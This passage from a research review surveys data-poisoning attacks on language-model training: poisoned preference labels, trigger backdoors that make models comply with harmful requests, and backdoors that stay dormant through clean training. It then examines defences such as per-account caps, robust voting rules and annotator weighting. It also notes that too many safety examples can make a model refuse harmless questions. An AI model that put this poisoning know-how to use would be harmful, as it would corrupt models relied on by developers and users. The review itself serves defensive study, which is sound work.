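The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with training sets of up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model still gave its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where 60% of the model's open-ended solutions contained the planted security flaw after the usual 200 examples. Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to make a model favour something it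 already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts its earlier training.

The type of access also mattered. When the researchers wrote the false examples directly into the training data, again as 10% of 2,000 examples, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open questions. An upvoted falsehood is paired in training with the odd prompt that produced it, so the model may learn to repeat it mainly after similar prompts.

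Switching from KTO to DPO also weakened the attack. Under DPO, false choices about the invented animal rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with 46 to 60 under KTO, and 5% of open-ended answers were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues call the effects of the two methods comparable, which seems to understate the difference.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests why DPO might have this effect. In 10% of its preference pairs, the favoured response expressed a negative stance toward AI and the other was similar but did not. DPO raised the share of those pairs in which a Pythia model ranked the poisoned response first from 6.5% to 98.7%, and for a Qwen model from 1.3% to 99.6%. Yet success on new prompts remained limited, possibly because DPO rewards the model for ranking one response above another, which it can do without making the preferred response likely.

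Suppose a model gives the accurate answer 10% of the time and the poisoned one 0.1% of the time. If training cuts the accurate answer to 0.05% and leaves the poisoned one at 0.1%, the poisoned answer is now the more likely of the two, as the poisoner wanted, but the model still gives it only once in a thousand attempts.

### Poison in more than one training stage

DPO offers much less protection when the attacker wants something the model can already do, such as comply with a harmful request. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the labels on randomly chosen preference pairs and added a trigger to the prompts in those pairs. With 1.5% of the pairs poisoned, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters complied with 92.8% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. With 2%, it complied with all of them.

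The attacker also poisoned the SFT stage by replacing refusals with harmful answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough for an attack success rate above 90% right after SFT. Clean DPO or clean PPO then reduced the rate to almost zero, but the backdoor remained dormant. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, or about 22 examples, along with 1% of the preference pairs brought the success rate to 100%.

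Sanderson and colleagues describe this as a better use of the same 1.5% budget than spending it all on DPO. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the two percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. More importantly, two doses can reinforce each other when neither is enough alone.

The effect was clearer with PPO. Poisoning 5% of the pairs behind the reward model had almost no effect by itself, but combined with 2% poison in SFT, it reactivated the backdoor in the larger models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted reactivation. A clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages also largely prevented it. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore approve a pipeline that is vulnerable as a whole, much as OpenAI approved several changes to GPT-4o that looked fine individually.

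Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO, arguing that its rewards come from fixed rules, so a poisoner has no preference labels to corrupt. This is true of tasks with checkable answers, such as maths. But GRPO can also take its rewards from a reward model, and a poisoner can then corrupt the preference labels used to train that model.

Clean training after an attack doesn't have a consistent effect either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors planted in pretraining, the first stage of training. In one test on models with four billion parameters, the backdoors were weak, but later training stages didn't remove them. The attack worked about 16% of the time after SFT and after DPO, and 12.5% of the time after GRPO. Smaller models were less affected, and results varied a lot between runs.

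### Number or share

If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, a company that gains users becomes harder for a fixed group of attackers to poison, because it collects more honest feedback. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the extra honest feedback doesn't help, and a per-source cap set as a percentage lets each source contribute more poisoned examples as the dataset grows.

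The main evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training text, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

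The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples:

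success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

According to this formula, if the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. If success depended on the poisoned share of the data, the attacker would need 100 times as many poisoned examples as before. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so five is only a rough estimate.

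The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as clean data grows, but other settings can change it a great deal. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 sixteenfold, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. In their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the attack worked well when the poison was spread evenly through the data, but the success rate fell close to zero when they put the poison at the start and followed it with up to 100,000 clean examples.

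Souly and colleagues tested only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not DPO, KTO or reward models trained on poisoned comparisons. For preference training, the main evidence is the fake-news experiment by Hillel and colleagues, where success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. But the lowest share they reported was about 1%, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number still matters most at far lower shares, such as 100 examples in a million.

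The likely reason the number of poisoned examples can matter is that, if training passes through the data once with a fixed step size, 100 of them push the model 100 times, however many clean examples come between them. Clean examples weaken the attack only if they push the other way, and very few do because a backdoor's trigger almost never appears in clean data. Hillel and colleagues propose much the same explanation for preference training, where the poisoned examples all push one way and most clean feedback concerns something else.

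The result should be different when honest feedback covers the same subjects as the poisoned feedback. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, both groups answered the same questions, and each group's share of the examples largely determined which way the model leaned. The share of corrupted data also matters for general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data without targeting any particular behaviour, and the model's predictions of clean text got worse as a power of the corrupted share. So a developer worried about secret triggers should probably count poisoned examples, while one worried about flattery or politics should look at the balance of the feedback on those subjects.

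### What the theory says about dose

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how many preference pairs an attacker has to add to make the trained policy match a chosen target policy. Their attacker knows the whole setup and can construct any pairs. For DPO, the number in their theorem grows in proportion to the amount of clean data, so the attacker could need a very large poisoned set. This appears to contradict the result from Souly and colleagues.

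But the theorem gives an upper bound. It shows that this many pairs are enough, and fewer might do. For the fewest that could work, Nika and colleagues prove a different bound, which has the form

poisoned pairs ≥ C − clean pairs

where C grows with the distance between the target and the reference model. Suppose C is 360. With 100 clean pairs, the attacker needs at least 260 poisoned ones. With 1,000 clean pairs, the bound is −640, which rules nothing out. The theory therefore doesn't show that attacks on large datasets need large doses. It also describes an attacker who wants to control the entire policy, which is far more ambitious than planting one trigger.

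*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can only reverse existing labels. It starts with how one reversal changes the DPO gradient. The factor that scales the pair's gradient always changes by 1, counting the change in direction, because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. For example, if the policy already ranks a pair as the label does, the factor might be only 0.05, and reversing the label changes it to 0.95 in the opposite direction. If the policy is undecided, the factor goes from 0.5 in one direction to 0.5 in the other.

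For the simple policies in their analysis, which score responses by adding up fixed features, this means that each flip shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. To make training settle on a target policy, the attacker has to find flips whose shifts cancel g, the gradient of the clean data's loss at that target. One flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, so

number of flips ≥ (length of g) / 2β

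With β at 0.1 and a g of length 2, the attacker needs at least ten flips. If the developer doubles the dataset by adding pairs that oppose the target in the same way, both g and the minimum number of flips roughly double. Adding pairs about unrelated matters should leave g almost unchanged. The formula is therefore consistent with both sides of the argument over whether the number or the share of poisoned pairs matters, because the minimum depends on how much clean data opposes the target.

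Flips that push in similar directions also shift the gradient further than unrelated ones. *DPOison-VL* (2026) shows that, in models that process images as well as text, an attacker needs a smaller share of poisoned examples when those examples do more to advance the attacker's goal.

In a test on 50 real preference pairs, Yang and colleagues flipped seven labels. The resulting policy was about 19 times closer to the attacker's target than to the policy trained on clean labels. A simple search found the right seven in a fraction of a millisecond. However, the researchers had built the target so that those seven flips would reach it, and the flips were 14% of the dataset. The experiment shows that an attacker can find an effective set of flips quickly when one exists, but not how often a small set exists or how well the method would work on a full language model, where the effect of a flip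 changes during training.

### Random mistakes take a much larger dose

Corrupting 1% or 2% of the feedback can be enough to change a model when someone targets it deliberately. Accidental errors have to be far more common to do comparable damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. Halving the average gap between the scores of better and worse responses required reversing 16.3% of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters and 32.6% for a model with two billion.

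Pairwise accuracy, which is how often the reward model ranks a pair correctly, barely changed at low doses. With 10% of the labels reversed, it fell by just 0.9 percentage points. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why. If 95% of people prefer one answer, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is 2.9. If random errors then reverse 16.3% of the labels, only 80% of the recorded votes favour that answer, and the gap falls to 1.4. The better answer still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change. In this idealised case, the order stays the same until the error rate reaches 50%.

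A smaller gap can still lead to worse answers. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to pick the best ones, and then scored the picks with a clean reward model. Picking this way helped less as corruption increased. At 50% corruption, it was no better than choosing at random, yet the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. The correlation between score and response length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed, so the reward model favored longer answers even when its labels were pure noise.

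The damage depends heavily on which labels are wrong. Wu compared reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences to reversing the 30% with the closest. Reversing the clear cases left the signal largely intact, while reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it. In the smaller reward model, reversing the close cases changed which response scored higher in 40% of pairs, compared with 23% for the clear ones. This is hard to reconcile with the SAFER experiment, where reversing the 5% of pairs with the largest reward gaps did far more harm than reversing a random 5%. The two studies reversed different shares of the labels and used different models and tests, so it would be unwise to protect only one kind of pair.

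Recorded preferences may also be least stable when the choice is close. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain why. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. One participant had picked an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer, which was wrong, as "specific and accurate".

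The experiment suggests that many annotators have weak preferences, and that a written justification is poor evidence that a label is right. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after people had chosen.

Language models are an imperfect replacement. Wu calmly told 15 of them that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the others accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Models were more likely to give in when their original preference was weak. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

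### The doses compared

The percentages below refer to different kinds of success, so a larger number does not always mean a more dangerous attack.

| Experiment | Training and target | Dose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO; claim about an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 examples | False choices rose from 5% to 51–65% |
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO; fake financial news | 100 added to 10,000 clean examples | 73% false choices, against a 34% baseline |
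| Hillel and colleagues | KTO; insecure code, open-ended | 200 of 2,000 examples | Flaw in 60% of solutions |
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO; false claims, open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 examples | 16% of answers poisoned |
| Hillel and colleagues | DPO; claim about an invented animal | 200 of 2,000 pairs | False choices rose by about 11 points |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO; harmful answers after a trigger | 1.5% of pairs | 92.8% success |
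| Sanderson and colleagues | Reward model and PPO; the same target | 5% of pairs | Almost no success without poisoned SFT data |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining; gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | Worked at every model size tested |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning GPT-3.5; German after a trigger | 50–90 examples | Over 80% success |
| Yang and colleagues | DPO on a simple policy; a chosen target policy | 7 of 50 labels | Policy landed close to the target |
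| Wu | Reward model; random errors | 16.3% or 32.6% of labels, depending on the model | Score gap halved |

Most of these models are open, and none of the open ones has more than 13 billion parameters. Size alone probably doesn't make production systems safe. Souly and colleagues found that larger models were no better protected across a twentyfold range of sizes, and in the PPO experiment only the smallest model resisted. The result with GPT-3.5 also shows that a commercial model can learn a backdoor from a few dozen examples, at least when a customer controls the fine-tuning data.

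The small models are a poorer guide to how a user's click on a feedback button affects a chatbot. Hillel and colleagues trained directly on the feedback, with one user supplying 10% of it in the main experiments. At Meta, an attacker would have to shift the classifier trained on users' heart reactions, and then overcome the other two rewards to shift the policy. Companies can also filter feedback or limit how much they accept from each user. None of these experiments tested an attack through the feedback buttons of a working chatbot.

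Real users already produce some of the feedback that such an attack would use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real chat log in which a user responds positively after getting a model to break its safety rules. The user may not have meant to influence training, but a pipeline that treats praise as a reward would still train the model on it.

The experiments also provide more evidence about narrow behaviours than about values, because they mostly targeted a trigger phrase, a false claim or one coding habit. The target closest to a value was the negative stance toward AI, where poisoned pairs made up 10% of the total and had limited success on new prompts. None of these studies tested whether a few hundred upvotes could make a model more deferential or more partisan in general, where honest feedback would counteract the change.

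## Capping what one user, annotator or incident can contribute

Under a per-source cap, the developer groups the feedback by source before training and limits how much each source can contribute. Suppose one account supplies 100 poisoned examples in a set of 10,100. With that mixture, Hillel and colleagues got a model to choose fake financial news 73% of the time. A cap of 10 examples per account would cut the account's share from 1% to 0.1%, and the attacker would need ten accounts to get all 100 examples in.

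An attacker who needs N examples under a cap of c has to control N/c accounts, rounded up. The attacker's bill is that number times the price of an account, so a cap doesn't help much if accounts are free and nobody checks who is behind them. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on AI coding assistants through their feedback channels, and assumes that the attacker will create bot accounts and agree to share feedback. Some of the assistants it covers were free, while GitHub Copilot required a subscription. Even if an account cost $10, the cap in the example would only raise the attacker's bill from $10 to $100, which is still cheap, so the cap's value depends on how well account holders' identities are checked.

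No published experiment seems to have tested a per-user cap against poisoned feedback in a language model. In the fake-news experiment, the effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned examples, which is some reason to hope that 10 would do little. A direct test would spread the same 100 examples over one account, then ten, then a hundred, and train with and without the cap. A cap of 10 should cut the first attack to 10 examples and leave the other two unchanged. Nobody can work out in advance how much honest feedback the cap would discard.

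### What counts as one source

For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from each user ID, according to the main text of their paper, or roughly 200 from each organisation, according to an appendix. A company with 50 accounts could supply 10,000 prompts under the first rule but only about 200 under the second. The team also split the training and test data by user ID, so the model couldn't do well on the test by learning the habits of particular customers.

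This cap applied to the customers who wrote prompts. The judgements came from about 40 contractors, who ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for the reward model. They averaged at least 800 prompts each, about four times as many as any one customer could contribute.

Annotators may also work for the same vendor. A vendor's instructions reach all its staff, so capping each annotator's contribution doesn't cap the vendor's influence. Ouyang and colleagues checked their results with a second group of contractors who had produced none of the training data, but they hired both groups from the same vendors. The check could not have exposed a slant that the vendors' workers shared.

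A single ranking can count as one source, since all its preference pairs come from one person's reading of one prompt. When the team shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by keeping each prompt's pairs together and dividing their total loss by the number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine responses counts as much as a ranking of four.

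Another kind of cap applies to each cluster of similar prompts, which limits the influence of near-duplicates even when they come from many accounts. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 324 people to provoke chatbots into harmful answers. Some of them mass-produced attacks from a template, asking for an insulting term for X that starts with Y and then changing X and Y. They probably meant no harm, since most were paid by the conversation and templates are quick. The cap would also limit the influence of a hundred people who independently report the same fault, even though their repetition is real information.

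If a cap of 10 examples per account resets every month and old feedback stays in the training set, one account can contribute 100 examples in ten months. A lifetime cap prevents this, but it eventually excludes new feedback from the most loyal users. A cap on the total feedback from any one week limits a sudden campaign, whoever is behind it, but it also limits a sudden burst of honest complaints.

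### How high to set it, and what to do with the rest

A cap can be a fixed number of examples or a share of the data. The dose experiments suggest using a fixed number to guard against secret triggers. For opinions on which honest users also give plenty of feedback, they suggest limiting each source's share of the feedback on that subject.

The developer also has to choose which total the cap is a percentage of. Meta's team rebalanced the million examples used for its heart classifier so that 10% had a heart. A user who gave 1,000 of those hearts would account for only 0.1% of the examples but 1% of the hearts. It is therefore better to apply the cap after any rebalancing and to count positive and negative feedback separately.

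When a source exceeds the cap, the developer can drop the excess examples or down-weight all of the source's examples. Down-weighting gives each of the n examples a weight of c/n, where c is the cap, so with 100 examples and a cap of 10, each counts for a tenth. If a poisoner's examples all push the same way, their total influence is about that of 10 full-weight examples under either method. Down-weighting represents an honest contributor better because it preserves the average of all their examples, while dropping keeps a random ten. But it takes more computing and still shows the model all 100 of the poisoner's prompts, which might help the false lesson carry over to new wording.

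### When a few people do most of the work

Honest feedback often comes mostly from a few people. When Anthropic reviewed its annotators for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. Anthropic did not cap their contributions. It looked at how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with the workers it liked. Every comparison counted equally in training. The workers' choices agreed with those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, so the model learned largely from the tastes of a small group.

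A strict cap of 1% of the final dataset per worker would have discarded three quarters of the data. The 20 busiest workers could have supplied at most 20% of the final dataset, leaving everyone else to supply the other 80%. But everyone else produced only 20 of every 100 original examples, so only 25 of every 100 could have stayed. Most of the discarded examples would have come from workers Anthropic had chosen to keep.

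The red-team data were almost as concentrated, with about 80% of the attacks coming from about 50 people. Anthropic reanalysed its results with statistical controls for the most prolific workers and for those who were unusually good or bad at the task, and the main findings held. Any developer can run this check with little effort. However, Anthropic used it to test findings about how easily different models could be provoked, so it doesn't show what a model trained on the attacks would have learned from those 50 people.

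Equal caps disadvantage experts most. Anthropic was not sure that all its red-teamers knew enough to judge, for instance, whether instructions for making a drug would work. If one chemist and thirty people who are guessing each get ten votes on such answers, the guesses outweigh the chemist's judgment. A developer can accept more feedback from people in subjects where it has checked their knowledge. This is practical for contractors, whom the company knows, but much harder for anonymous chatbot users.

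*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta lets no character supply more than 3% of the conversations selected for training, however popular it is. It also removes prompts that are close in meaning, and filters out preference pairs according to how much the two answers differ in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to score those instead of quality.

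The 3% cap per character is loose, since 34 characters are enough to fill the dataset. It also doesn't restrict a user who talks to many characters, and Nie and colleagues list no limit on individual users among their main constraints. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch increased engagement, but those tests compared whole models, so they don't isolate the cap's effect.

### Equal workloads, unequal influence

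Even when every annotator contributes the same amount, whoever decides which items each one judges can influence what the model learns, as *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows. If Alice tends to be stricter than Bob about health answers, and Bob tends to be stricter than Alice about political ones, giving Alice the health answer and Bob the political one produces more "unsafe" labels than the reverse. The model trained on those labels learns a stricter standard, even though both people answered honestly and did the same amount of work.

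The researchers tested this with existing ratings by 48 people of how hazardous video clips looked. Each person's ratings of 18 clips went into training, with three raters per clip. An algorithm assigned raters to clips based on their past ratings, without seeing their ratings of the current clips. A model trained on assignments meant to raise the scores rated new clips 7.0 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than one trained on assignments meant to lower them.

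In a second test, on the safety of chatbot answers, the effect varied a lot between splits of the data. Steering raised the share of answers flagged as unsafe from 16% to 72% with one split and from 0% to 5% with another.

The best remedy tested was to make half of the assignments by a rule that ignored people's past judgements, which cut the gap from 7.0 points to 2.8 with no loss of ratings. Fixing how many clips of each type a person rated also helped with the videos, but showed no clear benefit for the chatbot answers. The gap was only 2.3 points when the assigner had 16 past ratings per person instead of 288. A developer who uses an outside vendor could therefore assign at least half the work at random and withhold annotators' histories from whoever assigns the rest. These experiments trained scoring models, so it is unknown how much of the steering would carry through to a chatbot.

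### Caps built into the scoring rule

Capping the number of examples from one source limits its influence only indirectly, because ten unusual judgements can change the model more than ten ordinary ones. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, under existing preference training methods, a single annotator who misreports preferences can degrade the resulting policy almost arbitrarily. The alternative is a scoring rule that limits each source's influence directly.

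Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, call a voting rule Lipschitz resilient if, for some number L, removing any one voter changes each score by at most L, whatever that voter said. F malicious voters can then move a score by at most F × L. An average isn't Lipschitz resilient, because one voter can move it any distance by giving an extreme enough rating. The median isn't either, although it is usually considered robust. When only one person has rated a video, the median is that person's rating, however extreme.

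The researchers' simplest remedy is a median with a pull towards zero. The score is the value of z that minimises

z² / (2L) + the sum over voters of |z − that voter's rating|

When L = 0.1, a video that a single voter rates 100 gets a score of 0.1. If ten voters rate it 100, its score is 1. If ten honest voters rate another video 0.5, there are enough of them to overcome the pull towards zero, so its score is 0.5. Adding up to 15 attackers who all vote 100 doesn't change that score, but a sixteenth moves it to 0.6.

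Limiting each voter's influence also means that more honest voters are needed to move a score. With fewer than five of them, the second video's score would fall short of 0.5 even though they all agree. The problem is worse when voters use different scales, for instance because some are harsh and others generous. Allouah and colleagues' full method, Mehestan, first puts everyone on a common scale and then applies the regularised median. In their example of four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, their theorem guarantees the right result once every item has more than 128/L voters, or 1,280 if L is 0.1, though fewer may be enough. Halving L doubles this threshold. In simulations with 150 voters, an L of 0.1 made the results slightly worse when everyone was honest and much better when some voters were malicious.

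The guarantee doesn't transfer directly to a language model. In the voting problem each item has its own score, but a language model uses the same parameters for everything, so feedback on one subject can change its answers on another. The limit also applies per item, so a voter who rates 300 videos can move each of their scores by L. The rule works best when many people judge the same thing, but most chatbot replies are seen by only one person. The rule would suit a shared set of test answers that thousands of users rate, with the bounded scores then used in training.

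### Fake accounts and repeat offenders

A limit per voter still fails if one person can register as a thousand voters. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which should be recommended more widely, addresses this in two steps. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which has run the site since September 2023 and includes a version of Mehestan.

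The first step gives each account a trust score between 0 and 1. An account gets full trust if its owner confirms an email address at a domain where people can't easily create many addresses, such as who.int. Others gain some trust when trusted users vouch for them. A fully trusted user who vouches for k accounts gives each of them 0.8/(5 + k). Ten fake accounts would get 0.53 between them, and a thousand would get just under 0.8. The total can grow if the fakes also vouch for each other, but one user's vouching can provably add no more than 4.

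In the second step, accounts with little trust share an allowance. For each video, the total voting power they receive beyond their trust can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of those who rated it. Suppose 30 fully trusted users have publicly rated a video, so the allowance is 5. If three newcomers with no trust join in, each gets a full vote. If a thousand fake accounts join instead, each gets 0.005 of a vote, so together they have 5 votes against 30, and creating more accounts wouldn't raise their total.

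A chatbot company could use the same idea by giving all unverified accounts one joint cap. In the example at the start of this section, splitting 100 examples over ten accounts would then no longer get around the cap. But fake accounts can crowd out honest ones. If the three newcomers and the thousand fakes rate the same video, the newcomers' votes count for almost nothing too. Relying on institutional email addresses could also overrepresent people with certain kinds of jobs among the voters.

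Another option is to judge users by their record. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages from 200 examples, with about ten from each user. Half of the users were simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find them, the researchers trained models on part of the data and checked how often each user's labels in the rest disagreed with the predictions. They then compared ways of cleaning the data:

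| Cleaning method | Error with no trolls | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove the worst users, then suspicious messages from the rest | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing whole users did worse than removing individual messages, because even the trolls labelled some messages correctly. Combining the two worked best against ordinary trolls, catching 83% of the mislabelled messages, though almost half of the messages it removed were correctly labelled. In a second test, on 81 real conversations with Meta's BlenderBot 3, a method that considered a user's other messages again identified bad ones better than judging each message alone.

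The worrying results are in the last column, which covers gaslight trolls. These users submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and label them all safe. All three practical methods in the table made the result worse than doing nothing. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A filter that learns what is normal from the feedback has no basis for rejecting false labels on a subject if the only users who discuss that subject label it falsely.

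A cap doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on whether a label is right. Developers can use both methods, but judging a user takes several examples, so it makes sense to calculate each user's record from everything they submitted before applying the cap. An attacker can defeat both methods by using a hundred accounts for one click each.

### Corrections after an incident

After a chatbot publicly does something harmful, the company may collect or write a large batch of examples showing the right behaviour. These examples all push the model in the same direction, so together they can become a dominant source of feedback. A cap on each account doesn't limit their combined influence, because they come from many people.

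Suppose a model has given dangerous advice about a medicine, and the developer adds 1,000 examples of refusing such questions to a dataset of 100,000. The new examples are only about 1% of the total, but if the dataset previously had 50 examples of answering harmless questions about medicines, 95% of its examples on the subject are now refusals. The model may well start refusing harmless questions too, such as what aspirin is for.

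Experiments have produced this kind of overshoot. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made a LLaMA model substantially safer, but adding too many made it refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. The right number will differ for current models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to these older ones.

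A very tight cap can leave too little feedback to correct a problem. In the political-opinion experiments described earlier, it took a clear majority of opposing examples to bring a strongly partisan model back to the middle. A developer therefore can't choose a safe number of corrective examples in advance. It can instead add them in small batches, pairing each dangerous request with a similar-looking harmless one, and test after each batch for both the original failure and the opposite one.

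Meta's process has some of these features. It patches urgent safety and style problems with DPO on a small set of preference data, separately from the reinforcement learning for engagement. It also puts data about specific failures into SFT, where the amount is harder to adjust without repeating the later stages. In every round of annotation, whatever the latest problem, annotators say whether the model refused something it should have answered.

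## Weighting annotator groups when the data are skewed

Even if a cap limits every annotator to the same number of examples, the data can still be skewed, because most of the annotators may come from one group. Developers can correct this by giving some groups' feedback more weight. How much more depends on whom the model should serve, and the available rules differ on that.

### What standard training does with disagreement

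A reward model is trained on which response won each comparison, but not on who judged it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that without that information, standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the others. The proof assumes that data are unlimited and that every pair of responses comes up equally often.

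The Borda winner is not always the majority's favourite. Suppose 100 people judge three answers to a medical question: a blunt one, a balanced one and a refusal. Sixty rank the blunt answer first, the balanced one second and the refusal last. The other forty rank the balanced answer first, the refusal second and the blunt answer last.

| Answer | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to balanced | Preferred to refusal | Average |
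|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The blunt answer beats both the balanced answer and the refusal by 60 votes to 40, but the balanced answer has the highest average share of the votes. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives scores of about 1.55 for the balanced answer, 1.24 for the blunt one and 0 for the refusal. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer the balanced answer to the blunt one, when only 40% do.

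This may be a good outcome, since nobody ranks the balanced answer last. But if the refusal, which nobody ranks first, were removed from the comparison, the blunt answer would win. Whoever picks the responses that annotators compare can therefore change the result without changing any votes.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from its customers' preferences. Most of the customers are well-off and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This change helps the majority a little and hurts poorer students a lot. The researchers prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, but they also warn that catering to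 whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

The table below shows how the rules in this section, except the KL penalty, would treat the medical question. The results for worst-group optimization and the median are based on assumed scores of 2 for each person's first choice, 1 for their second and 0 for their last.

| Rule | What the model answers | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training | Balanced | People whose favourite few others dislike |
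| Standard training with equal weight for each group | Balanced, by a wider margin | The smaller group |
| Worst-group optimization | Balanced two thirds of the time, otherwise blunt | The group that is worst off |
| Population-proportional aggregation | Blunt 60% of the time, balanced 40% | Each group according to its size |
| Median of annotators' scores | Blunt | People in the middle of the range |
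| Separate models | Blunt for the sixty, balanced for the forty | Each group, if the developer can identify its members |

### How much a skew matters

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how training one reward model on everyone's feedback affects a minority. It used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model correctly ranked 67% of the first group's test pairs and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by two to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%. Accuracy for the larger group rose to 72%. Even a two-to-one imbalance was therefore enough to make the reward model wrong about the minority's preferences more often than it was right.

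To correct a skew, a developer has to know who gave the feedback. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. It includes samples that match the census in the UK and the US, but leaves out people who don't speak English or don't do online crowdwork. Clicks from a chatbot's users usually come with much less information about the person clicking.

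If nobody recorded which group each annotator belonged to, a developer can at least check for disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They used an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons favoured the more helpful response and half the more harmless one. The text of the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on one half, 77% when it was trained on the other, and only 53% when it was trained on both. A drop like this suggests that annotators applied different standards, though it doesn't show who applied which.

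### Weights that match a target

The simplest correction gives each pair a weight in the loss:

weight = the group's target share / the group's share of the data

Suppose a dataset has 900 pairs from group A and 100 from group B, and the target is half each. Each pair from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each pair from B gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Both groups then have a total weight of 500.

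The correction makes the data less informative, because a few pairs now account for much of the result. A common rule of thumb for this is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or 360 with unrounded weights. The developer paid for 1,000 pairs, but the weighted dataset is about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

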